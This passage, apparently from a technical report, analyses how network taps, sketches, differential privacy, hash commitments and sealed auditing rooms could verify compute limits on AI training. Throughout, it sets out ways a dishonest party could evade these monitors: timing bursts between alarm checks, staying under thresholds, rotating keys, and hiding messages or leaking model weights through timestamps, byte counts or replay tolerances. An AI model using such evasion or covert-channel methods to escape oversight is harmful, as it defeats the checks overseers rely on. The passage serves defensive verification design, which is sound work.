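A and B share their first three bits both before and after conversion, so the verifier can still tell that they are neighbors and that C is somewhere else. The same key gives the same pseudonyms at every tap, so the verifier can combine records from the whole site. The conversion is fast enough. In 2002, Xu and colleagues processed 10,000 packets a second on an 800 MHz processor, and a tap needs to convert each address only once before storing the result.

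The structure also helps an attacker. Suppose the attacker learns that the pseudonym 1000 belongs to the address 0010. The pseudonym 1001 has the same first three bits as 1000, so its real address must also begin with 001. The last bit must differ, so the address is 0011. Xu and colleagues show that every prefix-preserving method has this weakness, however strong its encryption.

Newer designs for encrypting addresses include several in the IETF draft *ipcrypt* (2026), which is not a standard. One preserves prefixes. Another makes records harder to link, but it would be a poor choice for verification because the verifier has to recognize the same machine from one window to the next.

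How often the key changes matters for the same reason. If the operator used a new key every day, a group of 16,384 H100 GPUs would appear as a new group each day. Each day's group could perform at most about 1.4×10<sup>24</sup> operations, so no group would appear to reach a limit of 10<sup>25</sup>, although the same GPUs could pass it in about a week. The agreement would have to require the operator to keep the same key for at least as long as a training run might last.

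Replacing addresses with pseudonyms otherwise removes little evidence, but it also hides little about training. Boschi and Trammell point out that timing and volume alone can make an activity recognizable. The size of the model and the division of the work remain as visible as before. At the network edge, an attacker could also link a pseudonym to a real server by sending traffic in a distinctive pattern and looking for that pattern in the released records.

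### Reporting only values above a threshold

The monitor could also use Sarbakysh and Moskvin's alarm thresholds, 1 MB/s and 2 GB an hour, as a filter and release only the entries that exceed them. The list for an honest inference service would then usually be empty, and the verifier would learn nothing about the service's busy hours or number of customers.

If the threshold applied to each pair of machines, an accelerator could send just under 2 GB an hour to each of 1,000 others, or about 2 TB in total, and never appear on the list. A threshold on each port's or pod's total traffic closes this gap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also warn that their rate alarm checks only every 15 seconds, so a prover could fit bursts between the checks until the hourly alarm went off.

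A threshold does not hide values above it. A declared training run would appear on the list with its exact byte count, which would reveal the size of its model, unless the report listed the run only as above the threshold.

It also gives individuals no firm privacy guarantee. Suppose the list names every customer network that received more than 2 GB in an hour, and an outsider knows that all but one of a network's users received a total of 1.99 GB. If the network appears on the list, the outsider learns that the remaining user was active.

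### Adding noise

Differential privacy rules out this kind of inference by adding random noise to the results, and the protection holds whatever the reader already knows. Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2010), in *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation*, give the standard definition. A randomized method is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set S of possible reports,

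Pr[report from D is in S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[report from D′ is in S]

This ε is unrelated to the ε that sets the error of a sketch. A smaller ε here means more privacy. At ε = 0.1, the factor e<sup>ε</sup> is about 1.105, so one person's data can make any report at most 10.5 percent more likely. Dwork and colleagues usually think of ε as 0.01 or 0.1, or sometimes as ln 2 or ln 3, and call the choice of value a social question.

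The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity of the result, which is the most that one person's data can change it. For a count, the usual method adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off equally on both sides:

noise scale = sensitivity/ε

Ignoring its sign, the noise equals the scale on average and is more than three times the scale about 5 percent of the time.

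Suppose a monitor reports how many bytes each node (one copy of a model, with its GPUs) sends in an hour. One user's traffic has no natural limit, so the monitor counts at most 1 GB per user across all nodes. The sensitivity is then 1 GB, and at ε = 0.1 the noise scale is 10 GB. A reader of the report could not tell with any confidence whether a particular user was active.

Adding 30 GB of noise to the hourly count would not hide the training run. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a node sends 483 TB an hour, so the noise would change the count by about 0.006 percent. A verifier who knew that the hour contained 360 steps would get 1.342 TB per step, with an error of about 83 MB. That implies a model with 671 billion weights, give or take 42 million.

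Differential privacy therefore protects users but not the size of a declared model. It hides one contribution among many, but the gradients make up almost all of the count. An operator could ask for noise large enough to hide the whole run, but the noise scale would then be 483 TB divided by 0.1, or 4.8 PB an hour, which would also hide the run from the verifier.

Noise obscures weak evidence more than strong evidence. By the same estimate, a node that only serves text sends about 5 GB an hour, which a noise scale of 10 GB would hide. The low-communication training that Scher and Thiergart describe sends 13.1 MB/s, or about 47 GB an hour. At that noise scale, an alarm set at 2 GB would go off at random, and one set high enough to avoid this, such as 100 GB, would miss the low-communication run.

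Most text users receive far less than 10 MB an hour, and capping each user's contribution at that level would reduce the noise scale to 100 MB. A cap that low would not suit traffic inside a cluster, where one long request can produce a cache of 23.5 GB. Protecting the person who sent that request would take a noise scale of 235 GB.

### Why repeated reports add up

An observer who receives the same kind of report every hour can average the reports. If a user does much the same thing each hour, averaging partly cancels the noise and the user's share begins to show. Dwork and colleagues give the general rule that releasing one result with ε₁ and another with ε₂ causes a total privacy loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂.

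The table applies the rule to the example, with a cap of 1 GB per user per hour.

| Hourly reports | Total ε if each uses 0.1 | How much likelier one user can make the whole series | Noise scale per report that keeps the total at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 times | 10 GB |
| 24 (a day) | 2.4 | 11 times | 240 GB |
| 720 (30 days) | 72 | No useful limit | 7.2 TB |

Even 7.2 TB of noise is only 1.5 percent of what the training node sends in an hour, so a verifier could still detect ordinary training after a month of well-protected reports. The noise would hide the low-communication run, though. If the noise were smaller, averaging the reports would reveal that run, but an observer could also average them to find the user.

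The agreement could instead cap what each user contributes over the whole month. If each user's traffic counted for at most 1 GB across all 720 reports, a noise scale of 10 GB in each report would give a total ε of 0.1. The monitor would then have to keep a running total of each user's traffic for the month, which is itself a sensitive record.

Dwork and colleagues distinguish user-level privacy, which hides everything one person does, from event-level privacy, which hides a single event such as one visit. For event-level privacy, they designed a counter that can repeatedly report a running total. It divides time into halves, quarters, eighths and so on, and adds noise to the count for each stretch. Any running total then includes noise from only a few stretches.

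The gain depends on the number of reports. With events capped at 1 GB and ε = 0.1, the noise in the running total after 1,024 hourly reports has a standard deviation of about 470 GB, which is no better than adding up the noisy hourly counts. After 4.2 million one-second reports (about seven weeks), the standard deviation is about 1.5 TB, compared with 29 TB from adding up the noisy counts.

### Noise in sketches

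Sketches need noise too, because a counter that few flows share can be close to one user's exact traffic. In *Differentially Private Linear Sketches*, Zhao, Qiao and colleagues (2022) add the noise once, before the first packet arrives. Every counter in a Count-Min or Count Sketch grid starts at a random number drawn from a normal distribution instead of at zero, and the rest of the method stays the same. In Count-Min, they also add a fixed amount to every counter, so estimates are still very unlikely to be too low.

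Their guarantee is slightly weaker, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which allows the probabilities to differ by a small additional amount δ. For a Count-Min sketch with a margin of 0.1 percent, their formulas give an extra error of at most about 2,000 packets at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10<sup>−6</sup>. That is about 8 MB of full-size packets, compared with the sketch's own margin of 50 MB for one second at 400 Gb/s. The extra error doesn't grow with the traffic, and the verifier can query a released sketch any number of times without further loss of privacy.

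One extra packet may add one to a single counter in a Misra-Gries table or subtract one from every counter, so a table with 1,000 entries can change by 1,000 in total. An earlier method therefore added noise with a scale of 1,000/ε, which is 10,000 packets at ε = 0.1.

Lebeda and Tětek (2023), in *Better Differentially Private Approximate Histograms and Heavy Hitters using the Misra-Gries Sketch*, reduced this to 10. They proved that if two streams differ by one packet, their tables differ by one in either a single counter or all of them. Adding separate noise to each counter hides the first kind of change, and adding one shared random number to all the counters hides the second. Their method then deletes entries below 1 + 2 ln(3/δ)/ε, about 300 packets here, because a rare name in the table could give someone away. The table's own error can be as large as 12,000 packets in a second at 400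 Gb/s, so these steps barely reduce the verifier's accuracy.

The advantage shrinks when a verifier merges tables, because the total noise grows with the number of merges. If both sides trusted whoever did the merging, the older method could do better for about 1,000 taps or more. Lebeda and Tětek also found that another published method relied on an underestimate of how much one packet can change the table, so it didn't provide the claimed privacy. Two parties that distrust each other would need to check the proof as well as the code.

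The figures in both papers are for protecting a single packet. To protect a user who may send 10,000 packets, the noise in Zhao and colleagues' sketch would have to be 10,000 times larger, 80 GB instead of 8 MB, which would make the sketch useless for one-second windows.

### If someone seizes the monitor's memory

Adding noise to the final report doesn't protect the data inside the monitor. *Pan-Private Streaming Algorithms* (Dwork, Naor and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of urine samples that Major League Baseball collected for a statistical study of drug use. Criminal investigators later used the samples, which affected 104 players who had tested positive. An operator could reasonably fear that a government would similarly use a traffic monitor for other purposes.

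An algorithm is pan-private if an intruder who sees its memory once, and then its reports, learns almost nothing about any one user. Ordinary sampling is not pan-private, since a stored packet proves that its sender was active. An ordinary Count-Min sketch is not pan-private either.

Dwork and colleagues show how to estimate what share of a known list of addresses appeared in the traffic. The monitor picks a random subset of the list and assigns each address in it a bit by a fair coin flip. Each time one of these addresses appears, the monitor redraws its bit, setting it to 1 with probability 1/2 + ε/4, or 62.5 percent at ε = 0.5. Because the odds are the same at every appearance, the bit is only weak evidence that the address appeared and doesn't reveal how often.

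Combining the hints from many addresses shows roughly what fraction of them appeared. If 200,000 of a million addresses appeared, about 52.5 percent of the bits would be 1. Subtracting 50 percent and dividing by 12.5 percent recovers the fraction, one-fifth, with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. The monitor then adds a little noise before releasing the result. A verifier could use such a count for outside users at the edge, though it would not measure bytes.

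The protection weakens if intruders return. Dwork and colleagues prove that no method with finite memory can do this job privately and accurately against even two unannounced intrusions. For example, the starting noise in Zhao and colleagues' sketch hides individual packets from someone who copies the memory once, but subtracting one copy from a later one cancels the noise and leaves the exact counts for the time in between.

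An intruder might repeatedly break into a tap in a prover's building. *Local Pan-Privacy for Federated Analytics* (Feldman, McMillan and colleagues, 2025) studies how to count events across many devices while hiding those events from someone who repeatedly breaks into one device.

### Releasing only a yes or no

Warhead inspections raise a similar problem, because measuring a warhead's radiation can reveal its design. Arms-control researchers have proposed an information barrier, a sealed device that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria, and shows inspectors only a green or red light.

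A network monitor could work the same way. It would calculate an upper bound on each group's training compute and show a green light if no group could have exceeded the limit. The model's size, the division of the work and the users' traffic would stay inside the monitor. The network taps that Baker and colleagues propose would also analyze the traffic confidentially.

An information barrier that shows only a green or red light withholds most of the evidence from the verifier. Nobody can re-examine a green light later with a better method or a new suspicion unless the prover has kept the detailed records and committed to their hashes. An honest inference service that triggered a red light would have to release more detail to clear itself, so the barrier protects secrets best at sites well below the limit.

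Repeated answers can also leak information. If the verifier could choose a new question each day, it could ask whether the model had more than 100 billion weights, then raise or lower the figure according to the answer. Ten answers would be enough to find the size of any model between 1 billion and 10 trillion weights to within 1 percent. The agreement would therefore have to fix the question and the threshold in advance.

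## How both sides can check the summary

Whether a monitor releases a green light or a full traffic matrix, its output describes traffic that no longer exists. A prover who controls the switch can make it report 1 GB sent from A to B instead of 6 GB, and the false figure might not be detectable from the record. The verifier could install its own tap, but then the prover would have reason to distrust that tap.

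Suppose the verifier's taps report 64 flows a second from each of 100,000 ports. The last three digits of a byte count look random to anyone who can't recount the bytes, so a dishonest tap could replace them with about 10 bits of stolen data. Together, the taps could leak 8 MB a second, enough to send out the weights of a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 in about a day if those weights crossed the tapped links at one byte per weight.

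To check a summary, the two sides need either raw traffic that someone can still produce later or a second machine that independently computes the same summary.

### Committing to traffic with hashes

A hash function turns any amount of data into a short digest, which is 32 bytes long in the SHA-256 standard. Changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two sets of data with the same digest. Once the verifier holds the digest of some traffic, the prover can't later substitute other traffic.

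The Secure Gateway Device in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* hashes the payloads on the north-south uplink in groups and sends the verifier only the hashes, while the prover keeps the payloads. At any later time, the verifier can choose a hash and demand the data behind it.

The device leaves headers out of the hash and overwrites any header fields that could carry hidden messages. For example, by choosing between two port numbers, a client could smuggle in one bit per request, or about 10 MB a day at 1,000 requests a second.

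Timestamps pose a similar risk. In Cankaya's research note on network taps, the tap attaches a time to each hash. Cankaya's later working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, drops this step because the last digits of a precise time could carry a message that nobody could check. Instead, both sides note when each hash arrives. The working paper also suggests that the tap sign a running digest of all its hashes, which would expose a prover who blocked some of them on the way to the verifier.

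### Where to cut the hashes

The two sides have to agree in advance on the hashing boundary, which is the number of packets that go into one hash. Hashing fewer packets together takes more storage but makes each challenge less work. The table uses the worst case in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, where 100,000 GPUs send 200 million tokens a second, each in its own 200-byte packet.

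| Packets per hash | Hashes the verifier stores in a year | Data the prover must produce for one challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 PB | 200 bytes |
| 150 | 1.3 PB | 30 kB |
| 10,000 | 20 TB | 2 MB |
| All packets in a month | Under 400 bytes | 105 PB |

The group of packets that a hash covers doesn't have to start or end where a conversation does. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and two prompts get answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash starts at token 31 of the second answer. The prover keeps an index of these positions, so it knows which conversations to produce when the verifier challenges a hash.

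Very small groups would expose users. A language model has a vocabulary of around 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered one token in a fixed template, the verifier could hash all 200,000 possible messages beforehand and look up every word of every answer.

Longer groups prevent this because the number of possible messages multiplies with each token. The paper assumes an attacker with a chip as fast as Bitcoin-mining hardware, computing 5.2×10<sup>20</sup> hashes a month. If about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each point in a sentence, that chip could hash every six-token sequence in under two hours, but only about half of the seven-token sequences in a month. The paper therefore recommends at least ten tokens per message, or a hash over about 100 packets.

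A traffic summary is easier to guess than a sentence. If the prover committed to a byte count below ten billion by hashing the number alone, the same chip could try every possible count in 50 microseconds. The prover can prevent this by appending a long random number to the count before hashing it, and revealing both if the verifier challenges the hash.

### Answering a challenge

The verifier can't receive the challenged payloads directly, because they may contain users' conversations or the operator's secrets. Cankaya proposes a sealed auditing room inside the prover's data center. It would hold at least three small computer systems, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The verifier's challenge would enter over a one-way fiber.

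The prover then supplies the data behind the chosen hashes, and each system hashes it and compares the result with the commitment. The systems also re-run the declared computation to see whether it produces the same output. A verdict leaves the room only if all the systems agree on it, and by default the verdict contains almost nothing beyond the challenged hashes.

The same room could check summaries. Suppose the verifier holds a summary for each second of the day and picks some at random for the systems to recompute from the stored traffic. If a share *p* of the summaries is false and the verifier checks *n* of them,

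chance of finding at least one false summary = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With 300 checks, the verifier has a 95 percent chance of catching a prover who falsified 1 percent of the summaries. If the prover falsified only 0.1 percent, the verifier needs 3,000 checks for the same chance.

Cankaya points out that the number of checks doesn't grow with the size of the data center. The method works equally well on samples of computing work. In a data center with 100,000 GPUs, 0.1 percent of the work equals the work of 100 GPUs running full time. At an H100's peak speed, those 100 GPUs would need about three years to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

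A challenge can fail in several ways. If the prover has no data that matches the hash, it has broken its commitment. If the re-run gives a different output, the prover may have lied about the work or recorded the wrong software version, or the equipment may be faulty. If the systems in the room disagree, nothing leaves the room, and the two sides investigate. A dishonest system could disagree on purpose to leak one bit, so Cankaya suggests an agreed limit on how often the systems may disagree.

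Cankaya also warns that a mismatch doesn't show what caused it. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, and a prover who knows the verifier excuses such faults could blame one for a mismatch caused by cheating. But a verifier who treated every bug as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. Testing beforehand would show how often equipment fails when nobody is cheating, but the two sides would still need a procedure for settling disputed cases.

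A prover can also hide messages in the small differences that arise when computations are replayed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that if the checkers tolerate slight deviations, a prover can hide about 0.1 bits in each token of a model's answers. A site with 200,000 GPUs, all serving text at full speed, could leak 40 Mb/s this way, enough to send out a 1 TB model in under three days. This is a worst case, but the paper considers it a far larger leak than those that remain through packet timing or faked hardware failures.

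Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data, might eventually make the sealed room unnecessary. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 requests a day, though larger models need more computation.

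### Why hashes don't work on every link

Hashes suit north-south traffic because the prover can feasibly store it. They also suit storage traffic, since most of that data already exists as files, such as training text and saved copies of a model. The prover needs to keep only one copy of each file, even if many servers read it.

Cankaya estimates that the equipment to hash all of a 256-GPU pod's storage traffic would cost $35,000 to $60,000, less than 1 percent of the pod's price. At one hash per megabyte, the pod's estimated 690 TB of traffic an hour would produce only about 22 GB of hashes. The prover might have to keep some files that it would normally delete, at least until the verifier had screened them.

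Traffic between accelerators is too large to store, so the prover would have to recompute it exactly. That is difficult because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. If numbers are rounded to four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two small numbers first gives a total of 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001.

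Cankaya thinks exact replay is possible if the prover records the chip model, the exact weights, the division of work between chips, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. The working paper reports a demonstration with Qwen3 4B, a model with four billion weights, using software that imitates the chip's rounding. The demonstration is a proof of concept for inference, and Cankaya hasn't optimized its speed.

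Replaying training also takes extra computation, because each step's gradients depend on the weights produced by all the previous steps. Suppose the prover saves the model every 100 steps and each step takes ten seconds. A challenge to a random step would then require recomputing about 50 steps on average, which would take more than eight minutes on a cluster as large as the original. Three hundred challenges would occupy that cluster for nearly two days.

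### Recording random samples of the content

The verifier could record some of the data as it passes instead of asking the prover to reproduce it. Cankaya's design puts a glass splitter on each of the 256 fibers that connect a 256-GPU pod to other pods. Each splitter diverts 5 or 10 percent of the light to an optical switch, which sends light from one randomly chosen fiber at a time to a recorder.

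Cankaya estimates that equipment to record 0.01 percent of the traffic, or about 20 Gb/s, would cost about $25,000 per pod, 0.2 percent of the pod's price. The splitters can't send anything into the cluster, so the verifier couldn't use them to tamper with a training run.

Storage would cost more than the recorder if the verifier kept every sample. At 20 Gb/s, the recorder would fill nearly eight 28 TB drives a day. A year of samples would need about €1.4 million of drives, more than a tenth of the pod's price. The verifier would have to check and delete samples soon after capture, or accept a lower sampling rate.

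The verifier needs to know where each sample belongs in the declared work. Cankaya suggests that the prover's software label each transfer with its job, training step, layer and data type. The auditing room could then re-run just that part of the job and compare the result with the recording. Unlike a hash check, this comparison can tolerate small rounding differences.

Baker and colleagues would also do the checking separately from the capture, in a small trusted cluster that both sides can physically secure. They expect both on-chip and off-chip methods to remain open to evasion until research on them makes substantial progress.

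The design also depends on having enough light. Cankaya calculates that splitters would work on the fibers between pods, though links at 1.6 Tb/s would probably need an amplifier for the diverted light.

Supply may be a larger obstacle. Monitoring 100 million H100-equivalent chips, the worldwide stock that Epoch AI projects for 2027, would take about 390,000 optical switches. Manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023, and Cankaya cites a forecast of just over 50,000 a year by 2029.

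### The odds of recording a hidden job

A sampling rate of 0.01 percent sounds low, but a training run makes a great many transfers. If each transfer has a 0.01 percent chance of capture and a hidden job makes 100,000 of them, the chance of recording at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)<sup>100,000</sup> ≈ 99.995 percent

In the four-server example, each server sends six pieces of gradient per step, so the group makes 24 transfers per step. If each step took a second, the group would reach 100,000 transfers in about 70 minutes.

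This calculation assumes that catching one transfer doesn't change the recorder's chance of catching another. Suppose the recorder captures each link for 0.01 percent of the time, or 8.64 seconds a day, and a hidden job makes all its transfers over one link within one hour. If the recorder captures its 8.64 seconds in one stretch, the chance that the recording overlaps with that hour is only about 4 percent.

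Splitting the same recording time into 8,640 separate milliseconds, spread randomly over the day, makes a complete miss practically impossible. The recorded volume would stay the same, but the optical switch would have to change fibers about 26 times a second to cover all 256.

Someone also has to recognize that a captured transfer doesn't belong to the declared work. If the check recognized only half of the undeclared samples, the chance of detection in the example would fall to 99.3 percent, or to 63 percent if it recognized a tenth. These figures assume that the check's mistakes are random, but a disguise that worked once might work every time, however many samples the recorder took.

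Traffic that stays inside a pod never reaches these fibers, so the recorder can't capture it however many transfers the job makes.

### Recomputing the summary on both sides

Much of this checking would be unnecessary if the verifier could trust the machine that makes the summary, but Cankaya thinks rivals should not expect to build such a machine together. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. This leaves the layout intact and is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to develop electronics that both sides could trust, and Cankaya says they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

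Alternatively, each side can run its own machine and compare the results. A glass splitter sends the same light to both machines. It has no logic to corrupt, so inspectors can check it under a microscope. The verifier's machine sends out the summary over a fiber with a second splitter, which gives the prover a copy of every bit. If the verifier's machine replaced the last three digits of its byte counts with stolen data, the counts would no longer match the prover's.

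The verifier's machine could still hide a message in the timing of its signals or in tiny changes to the light. To prevent this, the prover can place a repeater on the fiber that converts the light to an electrical signal and back, and sends the data on at fixed intervals. But the repeater could alter the summary, so a further splitter returns a copy to the verifier's machine for comparison.

This check works only if two honest machines always produce the same result. Exact tables and Count-Min grids easily meet this condition because they only add up packet lengths, which gives the same total in any order. Misra-Gries and Space-Saving tables are less suitable because their contents depend on the order in which packets arrive. Two machines that combined traffic from several links in slightly different orders could end up with different tables. Methods that round or skip updates at random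 would need both machines to use the same random numbers.

If their clocks differ by a millisecond, the two machines could assign up to 50 MB of a 400 Gb/s port's traffic to different windows at each window boundary. They could avoid this by ending each flow's window at an agreed packet sequence number instead of a clock time.

When only one side runs the full summarizing equipment, the other side can check the summaries more cheaply with a short buffer. The other side copies only the packet headers into memory and keeps the last ten seconds, which takes about 7.7 GB for a 400 Gb/s port. After the summary for a window is final, the two sides randomly choose a few ports, recompute their summaries from the stored headers and erase the other ports' headers. With one-second windows and one port in 1,000 checked each time, a prover who falsified the same port's summary in every window would have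 a 97 percent chance of being caught within an hour.

The ports have to be chosen after the summary is final. Otherwise, the prover could report honestly on the chosen ports and falsify its reports on the others.

### Drawing the seeds together

A prover who knows a sketch's seeds, the random numbers that determine its hash functions, can choose flows that mislead it. But if the verifier alone chose them, the prover would have to trust that the choice was random. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses a joint coin flip to fill in header fields, and a small change makes the method suitable for sketches:

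1. Before the window starts, the verifier picks a random number and sends the prover its hash.
2. The prover replies with a random number of its own.
3. The verifier's machine combines the two numbers into the seed and uses it for the window.
4. When the window ends, the verifier reveals its number, and the prover checks it against the hash.

The machine combines the numbers by writing a 1 wherever their bits differ and a 0 wherever they match, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. The verifier can't steer the resulting seed because it committed to its number before it knew the prover's. The prover learns the seed only after the traffic has passed, which is too late to exploit it.

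The prover can then check the whole sketch without having kept any packets. A Count-Min grid contains only sums of packet lengths, so the prover can rebuild it exactly from a small table of total bytes per flow.

Each window needs a new seed, because the prover receives a copy of the sketch when the sketch leaves the machine. If the seed stayed the same, the prover could send one unusually large flow, see which counters rose, and gradually work out where other flows would land. All taps can share one seed within a window, so the verifier can add their sketches together, but it can't add sketches from different windows.

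The noise that protects users' privacy must be hidden from the verifier, who could otherwise subtract it, but a prover who chose it freely could use it to hide a training run. The prover could instead commit to a number before receiving one from the verifier, then combine the two and keep the result secret except inside the auditing room.

The same procedure could pick the hashes for a challenge. It could also choose the fibers for random capture, as long as the prover doesn't learn the choice until the recording is over.

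### Comparing taps and counting lost packets

Two taps on the same path should record the same traffic. In the ring, the tap on A's port should show 6 GB leaving for B in each step, and the tap on B's port should show 6 GB arriving from A. If the prover altered A's tap to show only 1 GB, the totals would differ by 5 GB. To hide the change, the prover would also have to alter B's tap and any others in between.

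Real networks lose packets, so honest totals don't always match. Sequence numbers help to find the reason. When a RoCEv2 packet goes missing, the sender transmits it again under the same number:

| Appearances at A's tap | Appearances at B's tap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | Normal delivery |
| Two | One | The network lost the first copy, and A sent another |
| None | One | A's tap missed the packet, or it left by an unmonitored path |
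| One | None | B's tap missed the packet, or it never arrived and the transfer broke off |

Each tap should also report how many packets it drops when it can't keep up. Otherwise, a verifier couldn't tell an overloaded tap from one the prover had tampered with.

If an agreement allowed a fixed percentage of unexplained loss, even a small percentage could hide a lot of traffic. At full speed, the links between a 256-GPU pod and other pods carry up to 25.6 TB/s, counting both directions. An allowance of 0.01 percent would be 2.6 GB/s, nearly 200 times the traffic of the low-communication training that Scher and Thiergart describe. It would be safer to require an explanation for each gap and to look more closely at any pair of machines where gaps keep occurring.

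### What engineers have built

Most of the components exist, but they come from settings with less distrust. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses 60 Arista devices to tap, timestamp and record the traffic on its trading network, according to Cankaya. Traders there may try to hide their behavior, but they don't own the building where the taps are.

Hashing at network speed also looks manageable. Cankaya estimates that twelve parallel hashing circuits could process about 410 Gb/s while using 13 percent of a mid-range programmable chip. Researchers at Rice University built NetWarden on a programmable switch to remove hidden messages from packet headers and timing. Cankaya thinks a treaty would need the same functions in a simpler, purpose-built chip, which nobody has made.

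The complete Secure Gateway Device exists only as a design. Its developers ran a Python simulation that processed about 39 Mb/s, roughly a ten-thousandth of what a 400 Gb/s port carries. That speed is a poor guide to how fast a hardware version would be. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

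Amodo Design, an engineering company, has done the most direct work on tap hardware for AI verification. According to Cankaya, its engineers have compared the available ways to tap a network for signal loss, reliability and delay. They are now investigating whether glass splitters work under realistic conditions on links that send 53 to 112 billion symbols a second, the speeds of current and upcoming AI networks. The results will largely determine whether taps inside the cluster can be deployed soon at a reasonable cost, or whether engineers should concentrate on the north-south links.
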